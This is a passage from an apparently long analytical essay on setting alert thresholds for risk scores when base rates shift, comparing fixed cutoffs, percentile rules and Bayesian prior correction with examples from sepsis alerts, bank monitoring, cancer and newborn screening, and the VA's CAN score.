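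The formula doesn't determine how bad each kind of error is, and people disagree about that. England's guideline for urgent cancer referrals uses a 3% risk threshold, chosen by clinical consensus in 2015 to balance earlier diagnosis against overburdening the health service. If applied to individual risk, a 3% cutoff would imply that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Nicholson and colleagues object to using one figure for pathways that begin with anything from a cheap stool test to an endoscopy. That is a good reason to set different cutoffs for different pathways, but each cutoff could still stay the same when the base rate changes.

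### The same response in March and June

If a bank holds a payment in March and lets an identical one through in June, the first customer can reasonably ask what changed. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a single cutoff partly because it judges everyone "according to the same standard", which *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) calls single-threshold fairness. Both works concern demographic groups, as does *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), which uses one cutoff for all groups to comply with anti-discrimination law. The claim that people who arrive at different times also deserve the same cutoff goes a step further.

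*Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2018) defines fairness-across-time as the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment whenever they arrive. This requirement causes losses for an institution that is still learning. In the paper's example, a bank enters a new market and lends a small amount to its first 18-year-old applicant. It must then lend the same small amount to every later 18-year-old, even after it discovers that young borrowers repay. Outside trivial cases, the losses grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

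The weaker standard of fairness-in-hindsight requires only that later applicants do at least as well as similar earlier ones. Applied to fraud checks, it would let a bank raise its cutoff and hold fewer payments, but not lower the cutoff when thieves become more active. It is hard to apply to sepsis alerts, because a flag helps the patient who needs it but may take a nurse away from someone else. Changing the cutoff only at formal reviews seems a sensible compromise, because it treats people alike between reviews and still lets the institution correct its mistakes. Like most new laws, a new cutoff would usually apply to future cases without reopening old ones.

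*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the rule of treating like cases alike has little content until someone specifies what makes cases alike. Two patients with the same score, one in March and one in June, are alike in the relevant way if the score corresponds to the same risk in both months. If it doesn't, an unchanged cutoff treats patients with different risks the same way. The argument from equal treatment therefore depends on calibration as much as the argument from costs does.

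### A setting that auditors can check

If nobody has changed the cutoff, a jump in flags must come from the cases, the data or the model, so an auditor has one fewer explanation to rule out. A hospital that moves its cutoff also can no longer rely on the sensitivity that a validation study reported for the old one. Wynants and colleagues stress that a model has no single sensitivity; theirs caught 98% of cancers at a cutoff of 6% and 76% at 50%. For fairness audits, *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) recommends comparing yes-or-no decisions when the threshold is fixed and considering the underlying scores when it can change.

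When the Dutch bowel-cancer screening programme changed its cutoff, researchers were left with two incompatible sets of results. The programme sends people a stool test that measures traces of blood, and refers those above the cutoff for colonoscopy. It began in January 2014 with a cutoff of 15 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram and raised it to 47 about six months later. *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT* left out everyone tested at the old cutoff. *Socioeconomic differences in participation and diagnostic yield* kept them but reanalysed their results as though the cutoff had always been 47.

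The second solution weakens the case for a locked cutoff, since it suggests that an institution can move its cutoff and still compare periods if it keeps the raw scores. But this works fully only when the cutoff rises. When the programme raised its cutoff from 15 to 47, it had already referred all the earlier participants who scored above 47. If it had lowered the cutoff instead, it would have had no colonoscopy results for earlier participants who scored between the two values.

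Leaving a cutoff in place until a formal review changes it is safe only if the review has a date and someone has the authority and budget to act on it. England's referral threshold has been 3% since 2015, down from 5%, and Nicholson and colleagues say the reduction still lacks a robust evaluation. TD Bank's monitoring for money laundering is a much worse example. The bank made no material changes to its existing monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, although it added products such as the payment service Zelle. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* describes repeated warnings from regulators, consultants and the bank's own auditors. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The old settings were only part of the failure, since the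 bank also left about 92% of its transaction volume out of automated monitoring.

### When the score no longer means the same risk

The derivation assumed that $q$ was right, but it can tolerate some error. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a model can be miscalibrated away from the cutoff and still support the best decisions, provided that cases scored above the cutoff have a risk above it and cases scored below it have a risk below it.

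A prevalence shift can break even this weaker condition, depending on the model's inputs. An influenza model that takes the local share of positive flu tests as an input can raise everyone's score as the virus spreads. A model whose only inputs are fever and cough can't make that adjustment, so its scores come to understate the risk.

Suppose the base rate rises from 2% to 6% and nothing else changes. By Bayes' rule, a patient whom the model scores at 10% now has a risk of about 26%, and anyone scored above about 3.4% has a risk above 10%. A hospital that still flags at a score of 10% will miss patients it should flag by its own weighing of missed cases against false alarms. The number of flags rises during the outbreak, as a defender of the fixed cutoff would expect, but not by enough. When the base rate falls, the hospital flags people whose risk no longer justifies it.

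In Godau and colleagues' simulated prevalence shifts across medical imaging tasks, the decision rule could stay the same, but the scores had to be recalibrated. Recalibration reduced the expected cost of the decisions by 25% on average and required only an estimate of the new prevalence, with no newly labelled images. The researchers weighted both kinds of error equally, so the best rule was to choose the more probable class. With recalibrated scores, that rule gave the best results at every prevalence they tested.

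The cost argument therefore supports a fixed cutoff on the true probability, not on a raw score whose meaning has changed, so the institution may have to keep correcting the scores. If a score was never a probability, the formula gives no cutoff until someone works out what risk each score represents.

### When too few people can answer the flags

The formula also applies to each case separately, as though someone will always be free to respond. Corbett-Davies and Goel list limited resources among the exceptions to their argument for a single cutoff. When staff are fully occupied, a false alarm takes time that a true case needed, so it does more harm than in a quiet month. Wynants and colleagues make the same point about long waiting lists. If a sepsis score of 6 corresponds to a 6% risk, alerting at 6 implies that a missed case is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If overwork doubled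 the harm from each false alarm, the same formula would put the cutoff at about 11.

The Dutch programme shows how a shortage can make a fixed cutoff unworkable. In its first months, more people took part than planners had expected, a higher share of them tested positive, and PPV was lower than expected. Keeping the cutoff at 15 would have continued to send more people than planned for an invasive examination. *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program* lists the ability to match the cutoff to local resources as an advantage of the stool test. *Modelling optimal use of temporarily restricted colonoscopy capacity* reports a more sudden shortage in June 2020, when screening restarted after the first COVID-19 wave with 35% of its usual colonoscopy capacity. If the programme had sent its usual number of invitations and kept its cutoff of 47, it could have produced nearly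 three referrals for every available place. The programme could avoid this by slowing its invitations, but a hospital ward cannot delay when patients develop sepsis.

Institutions can also abuse this exception, and the argument for a risk-based cutoff holds for U.S. Bank. From at least 2009 until 2014, the bank set its software for detecting money laundering to produce a certain number of alerts each month, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a penalty notice from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The level of suspicion needed to trigger an investigation thus depended on how many investigators the bank employed. Staff regularly reviewed samples of transactions from just below the thresholds, and in November 2011 they found that an average of 50% of those reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report.

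The bank's testing came close to measuring the risk at the cutoff directly, although a report records a suspicion, not a proven crime. By the cost formula, ignoring cases with a 50% chance of being reportable makes sense only if an unnecessary review is at least as bad as a missed report. Losing an hour or a day of an investigator's time hardly seems that bad. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead.

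A possible compromise is to leave the cutoff alone but mute some alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* recommends silencing strategies to reduce the burden on hospital staff. U.S. Bank similarly blocked new alerts for 90 days on any account that had already triggered one. A limited review of three of its monitoring rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive, so a muting rule needs the same scrutiny as a cutoff.

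The two cases differ in how readily each institution could have added capacity. The Dutch programme faced a sudden shortage in June 2020, and its colonoscopy capacity was back to normal by September. U.S. Bank's compliance officers warned in 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". In 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, the bank still had only 30 investigators.

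## The case for holding the share of flagged cases constant

U.S. Bank tied its number of alerts to the number of investigators it was willing to employ. Many institutions with better motives also set their cutoffs by how many cases their staff can handle. When scores rise or fall overall, the cutoff moves with them and the share of flagged cases stays the same.

### How the cutoff floats

A percentile rule flags a fixed share of cases, such as the 10% with the highest scores. A top-k rule flags a fixed number, such as the 50 highest each day. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) shows how to convert a fixed number into a percentile. If reviewers can handle $k$ alerts a day and the system scores $N$ items a day, the cutoff is the $(1-k/N)$ quantile of the scores. With 50 reviews and 100,000 items, that is the 99.95th percentile.

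Whether a rule flags a fixed share or a fixed number of cases matters when volume changes. If twice as many cases arrive, a percentile rule flags twice as many, while a top-k rule flags the same number as before.

An agency that scores everyone once a month can sort the list and flag a fixed share from the top. A bank has to decide on each payment before it sees later ones, so it needs recent scores for comparison. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a fraud model that keeps resetting its cutoff based on the distribution of recent scores.

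Tax and benefits agencies use similar rules. In its audit manual, the IRS (2006) told planners to set each area's cutoff at the lowest score that would supply the number of tax returns they needed. France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, sorts files by the risk of overpayment, and its staff work down the list. According to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), they check nearly all of the top 1% and far fewer of the files below. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts every day.

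### Why an institution might want this

Suppose a team can investigate 50 cases a day, and every true case is equally valuable to find. The team will find the most true cases by investigating the 50 that are most likely to be true. The scores don't have to be correct probabilities, as long as they rank the cases correctly. This top-k rule, unlike the cost-based cutoff, doesn't assume that someone will always be free to respond. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general result of research on targeting that the budget sets the threshold.

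Holding the share of flagged cases constant still requires the scores to rank cases correctly near the top. In 2019 TIGTA, the inspector general for US tax administration, reported that in most classes of return, audits of the highest-scored returns had not brought in more tax than audits of lower-scored ones. The IRS disagreed and said its research data supported the scoring models.

A fixed share also lets managers plan. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale* (Korolev, 2026) describes a working system that screens blockchain addresses for signs of financial crime. Korolev objects that when a cutoff is chosen to do well on a validation measure, operators don't know how many alerts to expect. The system instead ranks every address on each blockchain so that it can flag a set share of them. An earlier version estimated the cutoff from a sample and was off by about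 1.35% of the flags, which would be some 4,400 alerts on Ethereum if the system flagged the top 0.1%.

Matching the number of flags to capacity isn't always best, though. Chan and colleagues imagine 100 people, each with a 10% chance of requesting a service unprompted and a 60% chance if the system flags them. If the service has only 10 places, unprompted requests would fill them, so a capacity-matching rule would flag nobody. Yet the best policy is to flag the top 30%, because the service hands out places at random among those who ask, and flagging raises the share of them who need it. In a simulation based on data from eight New York hospitals with a sepsis warning system, common ways of choosing the cutoff led to up to 40% fewer true cases being served than with the best cutoff.

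A floating cutoff also helps when all the scores shift together. If new equipment adds three points to every score, or doubles them all, the ranking stays the same, so the same cases are flagged. In the Swiss mammography study, flagging the top 5% of images from each machine would have removed the gap between the Philips and Siemens flag rates.

Laboratories screen newborns for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease of the lungs and digestive system, by measuring a protein called IRT in dried blood spots. They send samples above a cutoff for genetic testing. IRT readings vary with the season and between batches of reagent kits, so *Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening*, a US guideline (McGarry, Raraigh and colleagues, 2025), recommends a floating cutoff over a fixed one. It cites Colorado, where a cutoff at the 96th percentile would have caught seven of eight babies whom a fixed cutoff missed.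 In a survey of 13 state laboratories, states with fixed cutoffs missed 3.48% of cases and states with floating ones missed 2.36%.

Data from California support a fixed cutoff instead. *Cystic Fibrosis Screening Efficacy and Seasonal Variation in California* (Sciortino, Graham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed screening data from 7.4 million newborns. The state's fixed cutoff, set to flag about 1.6% of babies a year, missed 36 cases of cystic fibrosis. A cutoff adjusted daily to flag the top 1.6% at each laboratory would have missed 59. To miss fewer cases than the fixed cutoff, the daily one would have had to flag 4%, roughly doubling the number of genetic tests.

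Small samples probably explain much of this. California's five laboratories each tested about 260 babies a day on average, so a cutoff set to flag 1.6% of them depended on roughly the fourth-highest reading. A few high readings on the same day could push the cutoff above the reading of a baby with the disease. Cutoffs that floated weekly did better.

The Colorado comparison also mixes two changes. A cutoff at the 96th percentile flags 4% of babies, and Sciortino and colleagues say that programmes with floating cutoffs typically test 4–5%. Those programmes may miss fewer cases simply because they test more babies. (England, according to *The Variation in IRT in Different Ethnic Groups in England*, tests only the top 0.5%.)

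California learned that a fixed cutoff can miss cases when the test kit changes. A new kit in May 2017 reduced the share of babies flagged, but the state kept its old cutoff and missed two cases over the summer. It now uses a percentile to choose a cutoff for each new kit, then keeps that cutoff fixed and checks the flag rate every month. Some programmes with floating cutoffs also keep a fixed cutoff as a backup in case the floating one drifts too high.

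Finally, a constant share is politically attractive because it is easy to promise. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS more money, and the Treasury told it not to use the money to raise the audit rate for taxpayers with incomes below $400,000. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper, quoted the pledge that these households "will not see an increase in the chances that they are audited". Anyone can check such a pledge without knowing which audits were justified, once someone has defined the share. Two years later, TIGTA (2024) found that the IRS had chosen 2018 as its base year but had not calculated that year's rate, because it was still deciding how to count audits. A later TIGTA report (2024) found that the IRS had also complied for three tax years with a 2020 directive on auditing high earners and then stopped monitoring it.

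### The Veterans Health Administration's top 10%

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) ranks its primary care patients by a Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score. A model estimates each patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days, then converts the estimate into a percentile from 0 to 99. Several VA offices treat anyone at 90 or above as high risk.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* applied the model's original formula to 27.8 million observations. It took one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked outcomes the following March. From the 2016 group to the 2020 group, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, which the researchers equate to 18,288 additional false positives. They attribute the decline to a lower outcome rate and to changes in the model's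 inputs, including hospital stays, telehealth use and laboratory results.

The study's yearly classification rates show how much of this follows from the base rate. (PPV calculated from these rounded rates differs by about 0.1 points from the study's own estimates.)

| Scored in December | Base rate | Flag rate | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 9.99% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 10.00% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
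| 2018 | 3.89% | 9.99% | 47.3% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 9.99% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 9.99% | 47.8% | 14.2% |

If the flag rate is $r$, then PPV is $sp/r$. Here $r$ didn't change and sensitivity was about 48% at both ends of the period, so PPV had to fall in proportion to the base rate. Keeping sensitivity at its 2016 value and changing only the base rate gives

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.484 \times 0.0297}{0.0999} \approx 14.4\%$$

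That is within about a tenth of a percentage point of the study's figure for 2020, so the calculation accounts for almost the whole fall. It also accounts for about 17,300 of the 18,288 additional false positives. The high-risk list had about 548,000 places in 2020, and when fewer true cases fill them, non-cases take the rest.

The researchers suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, but they acknowledge that recalibrating the raw scores may not help a percentile score. A correction that preserves the order of the patients cannot change who is in the top 10%. Retraining could help only by improving that order, and the model would have to find 62% of true cases instead of 48% to bring PPV back to 18.3% at the 2020 base rate. When the researchers refitted the model without the inputs they suspected, none of the performance measures drifted any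 less, as one would expect if the base rate was responsible.

The model may still have deteriorated somewhat. When true cases become scarcer, a top-10% list has to include patients with lower scores to fill its places, which should raise sensitivity slightly, but sensitivity did not rise. The model's predictions for the riskiest patients had also become miscalibrated.

The percentile rule itself did little harm. If the VA had used a fixed cutoff, and sensitivity and the false positive rate had stayed at their 2016 levels, the high-risk list would have shrunk only from 10% to 9.7% of veterans, and PPV would still have fallen to 14.9%.

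The study links the pronounced changes to COVID-19, but the timing fits poorly. The biggest drop in the base rate, from 3.89% to 3.13%, came in the group scored in December 2019, whose 90 days ended by late March 2020. Even if no veteran had died or entered hospital in the last two weeks of that period, the rate would have fallen by only about a sixth. It fell by a fifth, so something else probably contributed. The researchers say that better data and revised diagnostic criteria can change an outcome rate, but they don't say whether either happened here.

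### Too few flags in a surge, too many in a lull

The VA's base rate moved by less than one percentage point. When the base rate changes more, flagging a constant share of cases can force errors that no model could avoid. A system that flags 5% of cases when 10% are true must miss at least half of the true cases. If it flags 10% when 3% are true, at least 70% of its flags are wrong.

In the earlier example of 100,000 cases a month, a base rate of 2% produced 6,500 flags. The table compares the original fixed cutoff with a percentile rule that always flags the top 6.5%. The figures for the percentile rule assume that scores in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread.

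| Base rate | Rule | Flags | True cases flagged | False alarms | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Fixed cutoff | 5,375 | 400 | 4,975 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.5% | Top 6.5% | 6,500 | 413 | 6,087 | 87 | 6% |
| 6% | Fixed cutoff | 9,500 | 4,800 | 4,700 | 1,200 | 51% |
| 6% | Top 6.5% | 6,500 | 4,190 | 2,310 | 1,810 | 64% |

In the surge, the percentile rule gives reviewers 3,000 fewer flags but misses about 610 more true cases. Its PPV of 64% would look like a success to anyone unaware of those missed cases. In the lull, it finds 13 more true cases but raises about 1,100 more false alarms.

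A rule that flagged only the 9% of patients with the highest scores would have spared nurses the surge of sepsis alerts in the 24 hospitals in spring 2020. By the third week after the first COVID-19 case, it would also have suppressed more than half of the alerts, whether or not the patients who triggered them were dangerously ill.

A floating cutoff is useful because it ranks cases and ignores the overall level of the scores, but this also means it responds in the same way to a laboratory kit that reads high and to a population that really is sicker. This does little damage in cystic fibrosis screening, because the disease is genetic and Sciortino and colleagues found no significant seasonal change in confirmed cases. When the flag rate there changes with the seasons, the measurements are the likely cause. We can't assume the same for sepsis or fraud, where the share of real cases may change.

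In Korolev's blockchain scores, the top 1% of addresses began at a score of 0.56 or higher on four of the five blockchains, but at 0.049 on the fifth, Gnosis. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell why. The model may simply give lower scores on Gnosis, in which case the floating cutoff corrected for it. Or Gnosis may have fewer criminals, in which case many of the flagged addresses belong to ordinary users.

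With a constant share, whether a case is flagged also depends on the other cases in the ranking. The VA's suicide-prevention programme identifies the top 0.1% of patients at each local facility every month, according to slides published by ISCTM, a society for clinical trials research. The same estimated risk could therefore qualify a veteran at one hospital but not at another.

Flagging more people in a lull can reasonably be defended when reviewers bear most of the burden of a false alarm, as nurses do with sepsis alerts, because they have time to spare and an extra check is little trouble for the institution. This defence does not work for benefits checks, because producing documents or receiving an inspector at home burdens a claimant just as much when the office is quiet.

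France may soon test this. Since March 2025, pre-filled income declarations for two major benefits have replaced much of what claimants used to enter themselves, which should reduce errors considerably, according to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). The change also makes many routine checks unnecessary. The working group on Cnaf's algorithm expected the agency to move some of the freed staff to checks guided by the risk score, and to check files well beyond the top 1%. The effective cutoff would then fall as errors became rarer.

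Most past checks were already wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* found that 35% of the households flagged by the earlier model had to repay money. Cnaf has since built new models, including one designed for the pre-filled declarations, and plans to leave at least 24 months between checks on the same household. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) adds that a human still decides whether to carry out each check. Going further down the list would also reduce the share of the burden that falls on single-parent families. The working group expected them to make up about half of the households checked if Cnaf stopped at the top 1%, but 40–43% if it checked the top 5%.

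### A steady queue whatever the errors

With a fixed cutoff, a change in the queue's length is at least a weak sign that something has changed. A percentile rule removes that sign, since a model that assigned scores at random would still flag exactly 10% of cases. The VA's high-risk list included between 9.99% and 10.00% of veterans every year while its PPV fell by more than a fifth. Monitoring the average predicted risk wouldn't have helped much either. It was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, although the true rate had dropped to 3.0%, which could be seen only in the outcomes.

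One of the VA's quality measures looked similarly calm. The share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020. Among those who received one, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. (The study labels this a false positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong.)

Logging the raw cutoff as it changes can recover part of the lost signal, because a sudden jump shows that the scores have shifted. Logging the actual number of flags also helps. On one blockchain, Korolev's rule for flagging the top 0.01% should have flagged about 13,100 addresses but flagged only 281, because so many had tied scores at the cutoff.

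*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a way to keep the protection against shifting scores without capping the flags. The method holds the false positive rate constant instead of the flag rate, by setting the cutoff from the scores of harmless traffic alone. If a new version of the model raises every score, the cutoff rises to match. If attacks multiply, the scores of harmless traffic don't change, so the cutoff stays the same and the number of flags rises.

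This works only if an institution has a supply of cases it knows are harmless and those cases keep looking the same. Computer security teams often have such cases, but Michigan's hospital did not in April 2020. Identifying its patients without sepsis would have meant reading their charts, and those patients had changed as well.

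## The case for correcting scores whenever base rates move

The cost argument for a fixed score cutoff holds only while each score represents the same risk, and flagging a constant share of cases does not take that risk into account. The institution can instead estimate the new base rate, work out what risk each score now represents, and flag every case whose corrected risk is above the cost-based cutoff. The cutoff on corrected risk stays at the level set by the costs, while the raw-score cutoff and the share of cases flagged both change.

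### Multiplying the odds

The correction is easiest to write in odds. If the probability of an event is $q$, its odds are $q/(1-q)$, so a 20% risk is odds of 0.25. For a case with inputs $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate $p$. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common these inputs are among true cases and among non-cases. In a prevalence shift each class looks the same as before, so the likelihood ratio doesn't change. Writing the equation once for the old base rate $p_0$ and once for the new one $p_1$, and dividing, gives

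$$\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\times\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Here $q_0$ is the probability that the model outputs and $q_1$ is the corrected probability. When the base rate rises from 2% to 6%, the multiplier is about 3.13. The score of 10% in the earlier example has odds of 0.111, which the multiplier raises to 0.348, or a risk of 26%. When the base rate instead falls from 2% to 0.5%, the multiplier is about 0.25 and the same score means a risk of under 3%.

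The correction multiplies every case's odds by the same number, so the order of the cases and the AUC stay the same. A hospital that wants to flag everyone whose risk is at least 10% can therefore correct the scores and leave the cutoff at 10%, or leave the scores alone and move the cutoff to 3.4% in the surge and 31% in the lull. Both methods flag the same patients, but staff can take the risk they see at face value only if the scores are corrected.

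The least controversial use of the formula is to correct models trained on deliberately balanced samples. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) begins with a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. If a model trained on that sample gives someone a 50% risk, the person's risk in a population where 2% are sick is only 2%. Flores and colleagues point out that developers intentionally train many medical models on samples more balanced than the patient populations in which the models will be used. These developers know the old base rate exactly and may have a good idea of the new one, whereas nobody knew the new base rate during the epidemic in April 2020.

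### Estimating the base rate without labels

An institution could measure the base rate by investigating a random sample of cases, but the sample has to be large when the base rate is low, and the true status of a case may take months to emerge. Two established methods estimate the base rate using only the scores of the new cases and what the developers learned from the old ones.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the model suddenly labels 5% of patients as having it. The real share need not be 5%, because the model misses some cases, raises some false alarms and still assumes the old base rate. But in a prevalence shift, sensitivity $s$ and the false positive rate $f$ stay constant, so the formula for the flag rate $r$ can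 be solved for the base rate:

$$r = sp + f(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

In the example of 100,000 cases a month, sensitivity was 80% and the false positive rate was 5%. For a month with 9,500 flags, the estimated base rate is $(0.095-0.05)/(0.80-0.05)$, or 6%, which is correct.

With more than two classes, the same calculation requires inverting the confusion matrix. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiologists had a version of this method by 1966. The method requires that every class in the new data also appeared in the old data, and that the model's predictions differ from class to class. It works even if the model is biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, but a poor model gives a noisier estimate because a small gap between $s$ and $f$ magnifies every error in $r$.

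The formula is unreliable when true cases are rare. Suppose the base rate has fallen to 0.5%, and the false positive rate is 5.5% rather than the 5% found in the validation study. The system flags about 5.9% of cases, and the formula estimates a base rate of 1.2%, more than twice the true rate. In a small sample, chance variation can cause a worse error. With a false positive rate of 5%, the system should flag about 54 of 1,000 cases, but if it happens to flag 49, the estimated base rate is negative. Lipton and colleagues set a class's weight to zero when their method produces a negative one.

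Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, based on expectation maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting a model when some of the data are missing. The missing data here are the true labels. The procedure is short:

1. Take the old base rate as the first guess.
2. Correct every new case's probability as though the guess were right.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and use the average as the next guess.
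4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

If the probabilities are correct, their average must equal the base rate, so the procedure searches for a base rate that, when used to correct the scores, produces probabilities with that same average. Each round also raises the likelihood of the new data under the model or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model gives only two scores, high and low. When the developers built it, 10% of patients were ill, and 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones scored high. A high score meant a 31% risk and a low score a 3% risk, and 26% of patients scored high. This month 38% of patients scored high. The average printed risk has risen from 10% to 13%, but that is too low because the printed risks are still based on the old base rate. Correcting them for a base rate of 13% and averaging again gives 17%. Repeating this gives 20%, 23% and 25%, and the estimate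 eventually settles at 30%.

With a model this crude, the confusion-matrix formula reaches 30% in a single step. When scores are finer, EM can use more information, because it takes into account how high each score is, while the confusion matrix uses only which class the model chose. But EM needs the original probabilities to be reasonably accurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first.

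Saerens and colleagues compared EM and the confusion matrix method on artificial data, using a neural network trained with half the examples in each class. When the true base rate in the test data was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate. On three medical datasets, with networks trained at a base rate of 50% and tested at 20%, accuracy rose from 67% to 76% for diabetes and from 68% to 76% for liver disorders. For breast cancer, where accuracy was already 91%, it rose by less than a percentage point.

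These results are encouraging for a base rate that moves from 50% to 20%. They are less reassuring for sepsis, fraud or cancer screening, where the base rate is usually below the lowest one that Saerens and colleagues tested. Their estimates were also least accurate at the extremes. An estimate of 3% when the truth is 2% would multiply everyone's odds by about 1.5. Accuracy also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, which few hospitals would do.

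Correcting the scores when the base rate has not changed does slight harm. With the base rate still at 50%, EM lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend running a statistical test first and correcting only if it finds a significant change. In their artificial data, the test detected every real change and raised no false alarms. Lipton and colleagues also advise correcting only after detecting a shift. They add that anyone estimating the base rate from recent cases must choose how far back to look, since a longer window gives a steadier estimate but one that may be out of date.

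### Results on medical images and text

Godau and colleagues tested recalibration on resampled medical images and found that it cut the expected cost of decisions by 25% on average, but their method needed an estimate of the new prevalence as input. The journal version of the study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that the prevalence can be estimated accurately and reliably from the data. It proposes a workflow for adjusting a trained classifier to a new setting without annotating new images.

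The 25% figure is an average over simulated shifts that treats all errors as equally bad, so a hospital that considers missed cancers far worse than unnecessary biopsies could gain more or less. Resampling also keeps the images within each class the same, which a real hospital can't guarantee.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, October 2026), a study of text classifiers, is more cautious. It examines models that take a list of options from the user and return a probability for each one instead of writing text. Its motivating example is a bank that lets a model route customer messages and sends a message to a human whenever the model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint, but after a service outage the rate rises to four in ten.

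Iqbal and colleagues resampled five public datasets to change the class frequencies. They set each model's confidence threshold to accept at least 80% of its answers on development data, then measured how many accepted answers were wrong. For Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, the average effect was small. Its error rate among accepted answers rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial news and from 3.1% to 3.9% on sorting questions by type. But an institution could face a single shift with a much larger effect than the average. On a hate-speech dataset, one simulated shift raised Jev's error rate by 22 percentage points.

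Jev had no training data for these tasks, so there was no old base rate to put into the formula. Iqbal and colleagues instead used the average probability the model gave each class on development data, which they call its implicit prior. EM with this prior reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, with no statistically significant change on the other three datasets.

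Using the true class frequencies as the starting point made calibration worse. On financial news, Jev's calibration error was 10.7 points without correction, 8.9 with the implicit prior and 17.2 with the true frequencies. The likely reason is that Jev was already biased, giving neutral news an average probability of 41% when nearly 60% of the items were neutral. Starting from the true frequencies, EM adjusts the scores as if this bias were a change in base rates. The $p_0$ in the formula has to be the base rate implicit in the scores, which for a biased model may differ from anything in the developer's records.

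Labelled data helped far more than prior correction alone. On hate speech, EM alone reduced Jev's average calibration error under shift from 27.1 to 25.4 points. Recalibrating on labelled development data before applying EM reduced it to 7.1. Most of the error predated the change in class frequencies, so an institution whose scores were never well calibrated should probably fix that first. Iqbal and colleagues call their results an optimistic case for prior correction because they too changed only the class frequencies. Neither these experiments nor the imaging ones tested repeated correction in live use.

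### Three policies for the same 100,000 cases

The running example can now be finished. As before, assume that scores in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread. On a scale where non-cases average 0 and the standard deviation is 1, true cases average about 2.49. The original cutoff of 1.645 then gives a false positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%. At a score of $z$, the likelihood ratio is

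$$e^{\,2.49z - 3.09}$$

At the cutoff this is about 2.7, so when the base rate is 2%, a case exactly at the cutoff has a risk of about 5.2%. Suppose the institution chose that cutoff because it reflects the costs, which means that it counts one missed case as being as bad as about 18 false alarms. To keep flagging at a 5.2% risk after the base rate changes, it must move the raw cutoff to

$$z_1 = 1.645 - \frac{\ln m}{2.49}$$

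where $m$ is the multiplier from the prior correction. The table compares this policy with the fixed cutoff and with always flagging the top 6.5%. All three policies are identical at a base rate of 2%.

| Base rate | Policy | Raw cutoff | Risk at the cutoff | Flags | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Fixed cutoff | 1.645 | 15% | 9,500 | 1,200 | 51% |
| 6% | Top 6.5% | 1.967 | 28% | 6,500 | about 1,810 | 64% |
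| 6% | Corrected scores | 1.186 | 5.2% | about 16,500 | about 580 | 33% |
| 0.5% | Fixed cutoff | 1.645 | 1.3% | 5,375 | 100 | 7% |
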